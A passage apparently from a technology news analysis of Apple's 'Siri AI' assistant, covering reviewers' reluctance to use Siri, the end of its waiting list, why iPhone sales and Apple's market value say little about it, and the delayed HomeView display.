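Ivan Mehta of TechCrunch had used Siri for little beyond timers and alarms for years, but on the day of the release he wrote that he now used it repeatedly for complex requests and for questions about what was on his screen. Pogue had largely stopped opening apps. But Pogue, Snell and Heer all said that the hard part was remembering to use Siri. Snell was so used to avoiding it that he forgot about it unless he was testing it. If even people paid to write about Apple's software forget to use Siri, customers who gave up on it years ago may take much longer to come back, however good it has become.

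Apple may have ended the waiting list because it had added enough servers to meet strong demand, or because demand was lower than it had feared. The daily limits show that Apple expects at least some heavy use, but a company would probably limit a free service that is expensive to run, whatever the demand.

Apple's sales and share price are no better as a guide to how well Siri AI works. MacRumors reported in October that Apple had become the second company to close with a market value above $5 trillion. By then Apple had also announced the iPhone 18 Pro, its first folding phone and several home products, and iPhone revenue was already growing at an annual rate of more than 20% before anyone could buy a phone with Siri AI. A rise in iPhone sales this autumn would therefore not show that people were buying phones for the assistant. Owners of an iPhone 15 Pro or any newer model got Siri AI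 free, so they had one less reason to upgrade.

Siri AI's clearest effect so far has been on Apple's product schedule. Apple had reportedly postponed its smart home display twice while waiting for the new Siri. The display, now called HomeView, went on sale on November 13, two months after Siri AI came out and eight months after Apple's last planned date.
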